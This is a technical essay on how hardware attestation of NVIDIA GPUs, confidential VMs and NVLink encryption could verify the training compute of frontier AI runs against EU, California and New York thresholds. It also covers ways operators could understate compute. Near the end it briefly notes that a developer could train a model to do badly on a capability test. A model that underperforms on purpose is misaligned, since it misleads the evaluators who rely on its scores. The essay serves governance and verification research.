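# Extending single-GPU attestation to cluster-scale frontier training runs

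## What one attested chip proves and how a training cluster is built

In remote attestation, a device produces a signed statement about its own identity and state, called *evidence*. The *verifier* is the person, body or service that cannot inspect the device but checks the evidence and decides whether to accept it. The *operator* is whoever runs the computers and makes claims about them. NVIDIA, the leading designer of chips for training AI models, offers attestation on its data-centre GPUs. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to training neural networks.)

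AI policy researchers became interested in attestation because chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, while advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. They want outsiders to be able to check how much computing a training run used and how the operator had connected the chips. Governments want the same information because AI rules often depend on a run's total number of operations.

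Each GPU can sign statements only about itself, and the largest training runs now use more than 100,000 GPUs. Extending attestation to a whole run requires some knowledge of what a single GPU's report contains and how the GPUs in a cluster work together on one model.

### From a fused key to a verdict

NVIDIA has published little about how attestation works inside its GPUs. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They instrumented NVIDIA's drivers, intercepted the drivers' traffic with the chip and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, so parts of the account are inference. It also covers only one GPU at a time, because the team's server had eight Hopper-generation H100s but their set-up did not support protecting several together.

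At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and as far as Gu and colleagues could tell, only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. This key and the hardware around it are the GPU's *root of trust*, meaning that everything the GPU later signs depends on them.

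When the server powers on, the GPU runs a secure boot. It starts from code in read-only memory, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) before letting it run. Each piece then checks the one after it, and firmware without a valid signature does not start. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

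Secure boot shows that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but not which of the many signed versions is running. So the GPU also *measures* its firmware, meaning it computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. It derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and some of these measurements, then signs a certificate for that key with the first key. The attestation key therefore depends on both the individual chip and the firmware it booted.

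The verifier picks a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the GPU through the driver, the software that the computer uses to control the device. The GPU puts the nonce into its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report, load different firmware, and then hand over the old report. The report also contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's own board.

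The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key through the device's own identity up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks CPUs and GPUs together, the GPU's certificates expire at the end of the year 9999. With an expiry date that distant, if a thief extracted the GPU's key, forged reports would keep passing until NVIDIA found out and revoked the certificate.

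Finally, the verifier compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of the correct hashes for each version of its firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, either local software or the company's cloud service can do this work and return the verdict. Intel's documentation gives an example in which two GPUs both have valid certificates, correct signatures, matching nonces and secure boot switched on, but only one passes. The other GPU's measurements differ from the reference values and its firmware versions do not match the manifests, so the result for the pair is negative.

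NVIDIA supplies everything this chain is checked against: the root certificate, the reference values and the revocation list. The firmware is also closed-source, so a match shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but the verifier has to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does. A cloud customer may accept this, but a government that wants to check a foreign rival's cluster may object strongly, as may the rival.

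### Joining the GPU to a confidential VM

NVIDIA built this for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and do not want the company to see their data. It is part of *GPU confidential computing*, a mode that shields data and code on the GPU from the machine it sits in. The mode depends on a matching feature of the CPU (the server's main processor), called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) on Intel chips and Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) on AMD chips. Both can run a *confidential VM*, which is a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one) whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's own software never holds. The CPU can also sign its own report, which includes a hash of the software that the virtual machine started from.

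According to Intel's documentation, a GPU alone does not make a complete protected environment. An exchange on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, shows why. A developer compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and was surprised that the GPU's attestation still passed. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but does not check the driver itself. The driver runs on the CPU, sets up the encryption keys and passes along every command, so a malicious one could undo much of the protection while the GPU's attestation still passed. Only the CPU's report can reveal such a driver, and only if the CPU's measurements cover it.

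For this reason, verifiers usually check both reports together. The verdict still involves judgement. In Intel's sample combined result, the GPUs pass, but the CPU section has the status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. Some verifiers would accept that machine and others would reject it.

Once the GPU belongs to the confidential VM, the two have to exchange data. But the CPU blocks outside devices, including the GPU, from the VM's private memory, and the GPU blocks the host from a protected region of its own memory. The data also has to cross the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, which an attacker with access to the machine could tap.

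NVIDIA solves this by passing encrypted data through ordinary shared memory, in areas called *bounce buffers*. When the driver starts, it and the GPU carry out a key exchange that gives both a shared secret, which someone listening to every message still could not learn. The driver then encrypts data and places it in a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it, decrypts it and stores it in its protected region. Results come back the same way. Anyone on the host can read the buffers, but will see only ciphertext. Each message carries a tag that lets the receiver detect any alteration, and both ends count messages so that an old message sent again fails to decrypt. Newer hardware can skip the buffers and encrypt the link directly if the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all support it.

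Gu and colleagues tested how well this holds. The contents of commands to the GPU's management processor stayed encrypted, but most of the bookkeeping around them did not. An attacker on the host could see when the driver made calls and could reorder, repeat or drop some of them by tampering with the bookkeeping. The team also tried to read about 4.2 million fields in the GPU's control registers from the host. With the confidential mode on, 1,042 of them still returned values, and no public document explains what most of these fields are for. None of this exposed the data itself, but it does mean that the boundary has small openings that outsiders cannot fully assess. The white paper also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the mode defends against, although an operator who owns the building has years to attempt one.

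This machinery also does less for an outside inspector than for a cloud customer. In the cloud, the customer verifies the host. When a training run is inspected, the operator is often both customer and host, because it owns the machines and decides what goes into the confidential VM. Some of the safeguards then no longer serve their purpose. For example, the white paper explains that programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, but in Gu and colleagues' account the user moves the GPU into its ready state. This restriction protects a user from a bad GPU but does little to protect an inspector from the user.

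### What the report contains and what it leaves out

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every item in the result that a verifier receives. The current version has 31 items for each GPU, and most concern the checking process, such as whether a signature was valid, whether the manifest arrived, and whether the nonce matched. Fewer than ten describe the GPU, giving its model, an identifier for the individual chip, its driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging facilities are off. No item explicitly reports whether confidential mode is on, so a verifier would have to get that from the measured settings or the confidential VM.

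Single-GPU attestation is solid evidence that a particular genuine chip was running approved firmware in a locked-down state, but it leaves much about a training run unproven.

Nothing in the list records how many operations the GPU performed. The chip's performance counters, which developers use to measure what it is doing, come closest to providing that record. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode, the setting with the strongest protection, turns these counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program was doing. A separate development mode turns them back on.

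The GPU's report also does not identify the training program, because the GPU measures only its firmware and receives the training code later as encrypted data. The CPU's report does include a hash of the virtual machine's starting software, which a verifier with the same software can recognise. That hash does not cover anything the operator loads after start-up, so something inside the virtual machine would have to record it.

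The report also does not identify the other chips in the run. One optional item lists the GPU's connections to switches inside its own server or rack, but nothing beyond that. A set of 10,000 valid reports could equally come from a single run on 10,000 GPUs, a hundred unrelated runs on 100 GPUs each, or 10,000 idle GPUs. The reports also would not show whether there were other GPUs that nobody had asked for a report.

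The nonce ties a report to one moment, and the combined result in Intel's sample expires five minutes after issue, but a training run lasts for weeks. Firmware cannot change without a reset, and a reset destroys the keys that the GPU shares with its confidential VM. If a GPU can still use Monday's keys on Friday, it has not been reset and is still running Monday's firmware. The keys therefore give a verifier evidence that the chip's state has carried over, but not evidence of what work the chip has done.

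### The cluster around the chip

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a current figure for the size of a single run. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas (凤凰网, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave the same number and said 400,000 more GPUs were on the way (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). He did not say when they would start running or what they would be used for (박, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, 2026).

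Some companies' total stocks of chips are much larger. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company planned to have nearly 1.44 million GPUs in operation by the end of 2026. The additions were to arrive in three batches of 220,000 between late September and late December, according to *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (凤凰网, 2026). A company's stock of chips is not the same as the chips in one run, because the same machines also serve users and run experiments. But the schedule shows how quickly the pool of chips available for a run can change, even during the run.

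A cluster of this kind has two layers of network. Small groups of GPUs share a *scale-up fabric*, a set of very fast links that lets them work almost as one large processor. NVIDIA's version consists of NVLink connections and NVSwitch chips, and joins eight GPUs in a Hopper server or 72 in the racks that OpenAI used for Astra. A slower *scale-out network*, made of InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the servers or racks to each other. At 72 GPUs to a rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks, which may no longer fit on one site. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes how these limits are leading Google, Cisco and Marvell towards networks that join data centres in different regions.

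These racks also differ from the machines in the attestation sequence above because they pair the GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's own CPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper names only Intel and AMD CPUs as partners for confidential computing, and in June 2026 Intel listed the H100 and the B200 as the GPUs it had validated with its service. GPUs in Grace racks may well be able to sign reports, but the documented pairing with a confidential VM does not cover the type of machine used for the largest run with a published size.

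### How many chips train one model

A neural network consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have perhaps a trillion or more. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step the computers run a batch of examples through the model, measure its errors and work out the *gradient*, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the error. They then change all the weights slightly and go on to the next batch. There are three standard ways to divide this work, and large runs combine them.

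- **Data parallelism** gives each group of GPUs its own full copy of the model and its own share of the batch.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the individual matrix multiplications inside a layer, so that several GPUs each compute a part of the same product. They have to combine their parts many times in every step, which is why operators usually keep this kind of splitting within the scale-up fabric.
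- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers, and the groups hand intermediate results along like stations on an assembly line.

A run might split each layer across 8 GPUs and divide the stack of layers into 16 stages. One copy of the model would then occupy 128 GPUs, and 800 copies would occupy 102,400.

Each of those 800 copies sees different examples and so arrives at a different gradient. If each simply applied its own, the copies would drift apart after the first step, and the operator would end up with 800 poorly trained models. In standard training they therefore average their gradients before anyone changes a weight. With N copies, gradients g₁ to g_N and a small step size η, every copy makes the same update:

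w_new = w_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

All copies of the model have identical weights at the start and end of each step. To keep them identical, the GPUs must average their gradients over the network at every step. With a trillion weights and two bytes per number, one copy's gradient is two terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of its 128 GPUs. In the common averaging method, each GPU sends roughly twice its share, about 31 gigabytes, which takes about 0.6 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. Without a fast network, the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting.

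Exchanging gradients joins many GPUs into a single training run. O'Gara and colleagues treat the fast connections between chips as a natural point for verification. This makes sense because a GPU that computes gradients for a model has to get them to the others. A record of which GPUs exchanged gradients would therefore come close to a list of the GPUs that took part, but a single GPU's report contains no such record.

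Close coordination also makes a run fragile. If one GPU fails, its copy of the model cannot finish the step, and the other copies must wait or continue without it. Failures are frequent at this scale even with reliable parts. If each GPU ran for an average of 50,000 hours (more than five years) before failing, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every half hour. Operators therefore save *checkpoints* at regular intervals, which contain the weights and the other data that the training program needs to resume. After a failure, they swap in a spare machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. They may also return to an older checkpoint when training has gone badly and they want to try different settings.

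Every restart makes a training run harder to verify. The set of GPUs changes, and a replacement must be attested from the beginning, with new session keys. The chips perform the repeated steps twice, but the final model reflects them only once, so the hardware carries out more operations than those that shaped the model. The checkpoint also leaves the GPUs' protected memory, is stored as a file, and is loaded later, possibly on different machines. A run of several weeks is therefore a series of shorter runs, and a verifier needs a way to confirm that each one starts from the file the previous one produced.

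## Deciding what a cluster-wide attestation must prove

Suppose an operator trains a model on 20,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second for 60 days. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

The accelerators fill 2,500 servers of eight, or about 278 racks of 72. This is a small run next to GPT-6 Astra's, but it lands just above 10²⁶ operations, where the AI laws of California and New York start to apply. The operator could make four claims about it, each harder to prove than the one before:

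1. Every device on the list is genuine and in the stated mode (the device claim).
2. These devices worked together on one run (the joint-run claim).
3. The run used a stated number of operations (the total).
4. No device and no work belonging to the run is missing from the evidence (completeness).

To support the device claim, a verifier runs the single-GPU check on each of the 20,000 GPUs, and on each replacement when it joins. A counterfeit chip or unapproved firmware would fail that check.

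The joint-run claim needs evidence about the connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call verifiable cluster configuration. One approach they suggest is to encrypt the traffic between components. If a chip can exchange data only with chips that hold the right keys, a record of the keys shows which chips could have worked together.

The total requires a measurement of work, because a genuine GPU with working connections may still have sat idle.

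Completeness is hard to prove because a missing chip produces no report, and the reports the verifier does receive can all be valid. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, distinguishes checking completeness, meaning that a company has no undeclared training runs, from checking the amount of compute it has declared. An operator could cheat by leaving some chips out of a declared run or by describing part of the run as an unrelated project.

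In the example, if the operator left out just 710 of the 20,000 accelerators (89 servers, or ten of the 278 racks), the evidence would add up to slightly less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ending the record after 57 days would also bring the total below the threshold.

How much evidence the verifier needs depends on whether the operator is trying to prove a minimum or a maximum amount of compute. Sound evidence from 20,000 chips can show that a run used *at least* 10²⁶ operations even if another 5,000 chips took part, since the extra chips could only raise the total. To show that a run used *less than* 10²⁶, the operator also has to prove completeness, meaning that no other chips took part. Companies have little reason to overstate their compute and subject themselves to regulation, so most disputes will be over claims that a run stayed below a threshold.

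### What the laws add up

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the current thresholds for advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on further duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks. The example run would cross this threshold on its sixth day.

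After the main training run, called *pre-training*, a company usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on narrower data, and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. According to *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, the total covers methods meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This wording leaves it unclear whether work done after release counts.

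Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025), a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, whether it comes before or after release. A provider that expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep monitoring its compute throughout that life. The guidelines are not legally binding (European Commission, *General FAQ*), but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

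If a different company modifies the model, it normally takes on a provider's obligations only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. To apply this rule, a verifier needs reliable compute totals for both the original run and the modification.

California SB 53's threshold is more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If this is read literally, a developer that starts from another company's model would have to include the compute that company used, but may have no evidence of the amount beyond what that company published.

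New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. The original version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models made from them by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. The amended law dropped the cost test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement wording, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, as California does. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

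All three laws therefore count later fine-tuning by the same developer toward the total, so evidence about the original run alone can miss part of it. Suppose the operator in the example stops pre-training after 55 days, at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American thresholds. If 1,000 accelerators then fine-tune the model for 58 days, the total passes 10²⁶. Those accelerators may be in another building, and the fine-tuning may start months after the main cluster has been reassigned. A verifier with perfect evidence about only the original 20,000 chips would wrongly conclude that the model was still below the thresholds.

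### Legal totals and hardware totals

The European guidelines are much more detailed than the American laws about which operations to include in the total. Some of these operations may take place outside the training cluster. For instance, a provider may have an existing model generate text and then train a new model on the best of it. Unless the text is publicly accessible, the provider must include the computation used to generate all of it, including any text it discarded. The GPUs that generated the text may never have exchanged gradients with the training cluster, so a list of the chips that exchanged gradients would leave them out.

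Some other work on the training cluster need not count. The European Commission lets providers exclude safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Providers can also exclude the recomputation of activations, the intermediate results of running examples through the model. GPUs often discard activations to save memory and calculate them again when needed. A counter on the chip cannot distinguish this second calculation from other work.

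A cluster may therefore perform more or fewer operations than the legal total for the model it trained. To calculate the legal total from the cluster's operation count, a verifier has to know what each piece of work was for, so some designs keep a FLOP log, a record of the operations that could have influenced a given piece of data.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention synthetic data in their definitions of a frontier model. A company could reasonably calculate different compute totals for the same model under EU and California rules, so an attested total would need to include the counting rule used.

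The European guidelines accept two methods of estimating a total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak speed and U is the average share of that peak achieved during the run. If the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. In the example, chips with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to average 40% of that peak. For NVIDIA's older H100, the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, so the same run would need about 40,000 H100s.

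The other method starts from the model. For a large language model of the standard "dense" kind, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four to work out the gradient. A model with a trillion weights would reach the example's total after about 17 trillion tokens.

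Single-GPU attestation can help with the hardware method. It identifies the chips and their type, so a verifier can count the chips to get N and look up H. If the verifier also records when each chip joined and left, it can work out L. It cannot get U from the GPU's report. Without U, the verifier can calculate only an upper limit, which in the example is 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the true total.

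For smaller clusters, an upper limit on the number of operations may be enough. With chips of this speed, 7,000 accelerators could not reach 10²⁶ operations in 60 days even if they never paused. If the verifier knew that no other chips took part and that nobody trained the model further, it would not need to count operations. It would have to calculate the limit from the chips' peak speed in their fastest number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and the European guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

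Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods as a possible check on a declared total. This is useful because the methods use different inputs, so an operator that understates its utilisation would also have to understate the size of the model or the amount of data. But the check does not reveal chips or training stages that the operator has left out of both calculations.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, partly because providers have to make their first estimate before training begins. A provider could report the example run as 8 × 10²⁵ operations and still be within the margin. In Europe this would make no difference, because the actual and reported figures are both far above the 10²⁵ threshold. But the run exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ by less than 4%, and that law's definition has no margin of error. A verifier would therefore need much better evidence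 than a European regulator does to decide whether the model falls under SB 53.

### Which rules need which claims

Some rules concern the hardware rather than the finished model. US export controls limit who can obtain advanced chips, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip owners could use attestation to show that they have not transferred their chips. Showing this would require the device claim and some evidence of location.

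US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, had both kinds of rule. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it also required cloud companies to report clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Under these rules, a cluster below the reporting threshold could still train a model that had to be reported. For example, a cluster with a peak of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, half the threshold, would pass 10²⁶ operations in under 58 days if its accelerators ran at 40% of their peak.

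| Rule | What the operator would have to show | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | It still has the chips it acquired | Device claim, plus location |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | The speed and connections of a cluster | Device claim, plus a record of the connections |
| EU AI Act, SB 53 or RAISE Act, for a model above the threshold | A total of at least the threshold | Device claim, joint-run claim and total |
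| The same laws, for a model below the threshold | A total below the threshold, including later training | All four |
| A treaty limit on training compute | No model above the limit | All four, for every chip the state could use |

None of the three current laws requires proof of this kind. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them or of finding undisclosed runs. The European notification consists of a total to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it. The Commission can then request information and, since August 2026, impose fines, but it does not receive signed evidence from the chips.

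Parts of these laws also depend on planned compute, which a chip cannot attest because the work has not yet been done. SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, and European providers must estimate their total before the large run starts. Attestation could later show that the operator kept to its plan, or that it should have notified the authorities sooner.

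California could ask for more later, because from January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider how far outsiders can verify whether a model is covered. It must also aim for definitions that are simple and let developers know early whether the law applies to them, and these aims may conflict. A compute total that includes every later round of fine-tuning is hard for an outsider to verify and is not final until the developer stops working on the model.

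### Whether the total is worth proving

Proving a model's total training compute would take a lot of engineering, and researchers disagree about how much a verifier would learn from it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) see it as a useful starting point in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A limit on training compute would be one simple way for states to define a promise to each other not to build models beyond existing capabilities. They propose sealing each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can observe everything going in and out. Each device would sign detailed claims about its own work, and the devices would combine these into a statement that training the model took fewer than a given number of operations. A rival would learn that the model was within the limit, but not the exact total or how the developer had trained it.

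Their system could also support a claim that a particular set of devices had never trained a model above the limit. That claim would be complete for those devices, but a rival could not tell from it whether the state had other chips elsewhere.

Erben and colleagues defend compute as a measure because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and cost, a company can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing the company's secrets. They know of no better indicator available before a model's release. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, and its division between training a model and running it, among the few properties that outsiders could verify now or soon.

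Rivals may want to know much more than aggregate figures. An agreement between the United States and China might ban certain kinds of training or require safety tests at certain points, and inspectors could not check either from a total. Some designers of verification systems therefore expect such figures not to be enough between hostile states, and would rather keep evidence of individual pieces of work that inspectors could sample later.

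Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that newer models gain much of their ability from reasoning at length during use, which the training total does not include. Distillation causes a similar problem because a small model can gain abilities from a large one. The European guidelines do not require the small model's total to include the compute used to train the large one, and New York has removed its distillation clause.

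Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure because tens of models were likely to pass it within months. According to the report, the Commission had not committed to doing so. Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would offset less than two years of growth.

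Totals are still a reasonable first target, although these are good reasons not to base a treaty on them alone. Under the existing laws, the total determines whether a company has obligations, however well or poorly it predicts danger. The more detailed forms of verification also need much of the same groundwork. If a verifier establishes that 19,000 chips ran only permitted code, it still has to find out what the other 1,000 were doing. A system that could identify every chip in a run and account for each chip's time would have most of what it needs to calculate a total, and any stricter rule about the run would depend on that system too.

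It is much less certain whether anyone can build such a system in time. Ansari judges that on-chip counters for governance still need research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, then another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware verification between states is feasible. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

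A treaty could also limit what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. Petrie and colleagues describe this approach as more sophisticated. A state would prove that a model scored no higher than a set limit on an automated test of its abilities, possibly without revealing the model. They warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

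A limit on test scores would require a different kind of attestation, one proving that the operator tested the real model with the right questions and the agreed program, and reported the true score. According to the UN board, confidential computing can already support some tests of this kind. The developer supplies a private model, the evaluator supplies private test questions, and both inspect the program that runs the test but learn only its result. The board does not expect this confidentiality to hold against every attack a state could mount. The result also covers only the model tested, so the evaluator would still have to find out whether the developer had a stronger model that it never submitted.

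## Attesting every GPU and switch in a server or rack

To support the device claim for a whole server or rack, a verifier has to check both its GPUs and the NVSwitch chips that connect them. The switches run their own firmware and carry most of the data the GPUs send each other. A switch with altered firmware could copy that data or pass it to an unattested GPU.

NVIDIA's first version of GPU confidential computing, released in 2023, allowed only one GPU for each confidential VM, and a GPU in that mode could not exchange data directly with another. NVIDIA has since introduced several ways to protect a group of GPUs, which differ in which links they encrypt and what the verifier must take on trust.

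### Hopper: the whole server in one virtual machine

NVIDIA's first multi-GPU mode was Protected PCIe, for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. The host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips to a single confidential VM. Data between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but data between GPUs travels over NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

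Those links are protected because the host assigns every GPU and switch on the scale-up fabric to one VM, so no other customer's software can send or receive anything on the fabric. Someone with a probe on the circuit board could still read the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices that tap a bus among the goals of confidential computing, but Protected PCIe does not meet that goal for NVLink.

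An inspector of a training run cares more about extra chips than about eavesdropping, and this mode helps find them. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. In the release notes for its August 2025 software, NVIDIA (2025) allows only eight GPUs and four switches in one VM. If a server in this mode produces only seven GPU reports, either a GPU has failed or someone has interfered with the evidence. The operator would have to hide the whole server to hide one GPU.

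Protected PCIe is less well suited to training that lasts for weeks, because it cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running. Systems normally replace keys periodically, since an attacker has more material to work with the more data a key protects. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with access to the machine could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the key. The counter that numbers the encrypted messages can also run out, which makes transfers fail and crashes the program. The remedy for both problems is to shut down the VM and start it again, after which the verifier has to attest all twelve chips again. Protected PCIe also works only in air-cooled servers.

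### Blackwell: encrypted links and shared switches

NVIDIA built encryption hardware into NVLink in the Blackwell generation. The GPUs can encrypt and decrypt at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

The software took longer to arrive. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited Blackwell to one GPU per VM. A user in the forum thread later reported that eight-GPU B200 servers worked with a newer driver and full NVLink encryption.

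According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company now supports the mode on both B200 and B300 servers and has tested a model with 397 billion weights on a B300 server with confidential computing switched on. NVIDIA does not give the number of GPUs used, but at one byte per weight the model takes up 397 gigabytes, and a B300 GPU has about 287 gigabytes of memory. More than one GPU must therefore have worked together in confidential mode, although they were running a finished model, not training one.

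Blackwell servers also treat the switches differently. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of how this works. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, so they have a commercial interest in the technology, but much of the paper covers its weaknesses. On a Blackwell server, the host keeps control of the switches and runs a program, the *fabric manager*, that divides the GPUs into *partitions*, groups whose members can reach each other over NVLink. The host can then give each partition to a different confidential VM.

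With partitions, a cloud company can rent out two GPUs in confidential mode without wasting the other six, but the VM no longer controls the switches. Yin and Wang list the evidence available to a customer's software: reports from the CPU and the GPUs, and the health of its NVLink connections. They list no reports from the switches. Blackwell protects the data on the links better than Hopper does, but gives a verifier less evidence about the switches.

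### Racks of 72 GPUs

The attestation capabilities of the Grace Blackwell racks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are harder to establish. A confidential VM on an Arm-based processor such as Grace would normally depend on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the counterpart of Intel's TDX. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Grace lacks CCA because NVIDIA fixed the chip's design before Arm finished the specification.

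The GPUs in these racks are less of an obstacle. In another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user who was told that a small desktop machine with a Grace Blackwell chip did not support confidential computing asked whether the same was true of all Grace Blackwell chips. The user was told that the limitation applied only to the desktop machine's chip, which suggests that the full-size versions could support confidential computing.

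In October 2026 NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud extended its support to machines built on the newer GB300 version of the rack. On the same day NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run its software directly on a dedicated server, without a virtual machine. This may be how NVIDIA works around the feature missing from Grace, but Sina does not connect the two or give details of what the racks encrypt and sign.

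Confidential Bare Metal protects an AI company from the owner of the data centre. NVIDIA says on its product page that AI labs operate and verify the environment themselves and do not have to trust the infrastructure provider. In an inspection, however, the verifier usually wants to check the lab, and in this mode the lab chooses everything that runs on the machine. The verifier would need signed evidence of that software. In the other modes, this evidence comes from the CPU's report on the confidential VM.

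NVIDIA makes much larger claims for its next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it describes as a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. In coverage of the January 2026 launch, VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink fabric, and StorageReview called it the first platform to provide NVIDIA's confidential computing across an entire rack.

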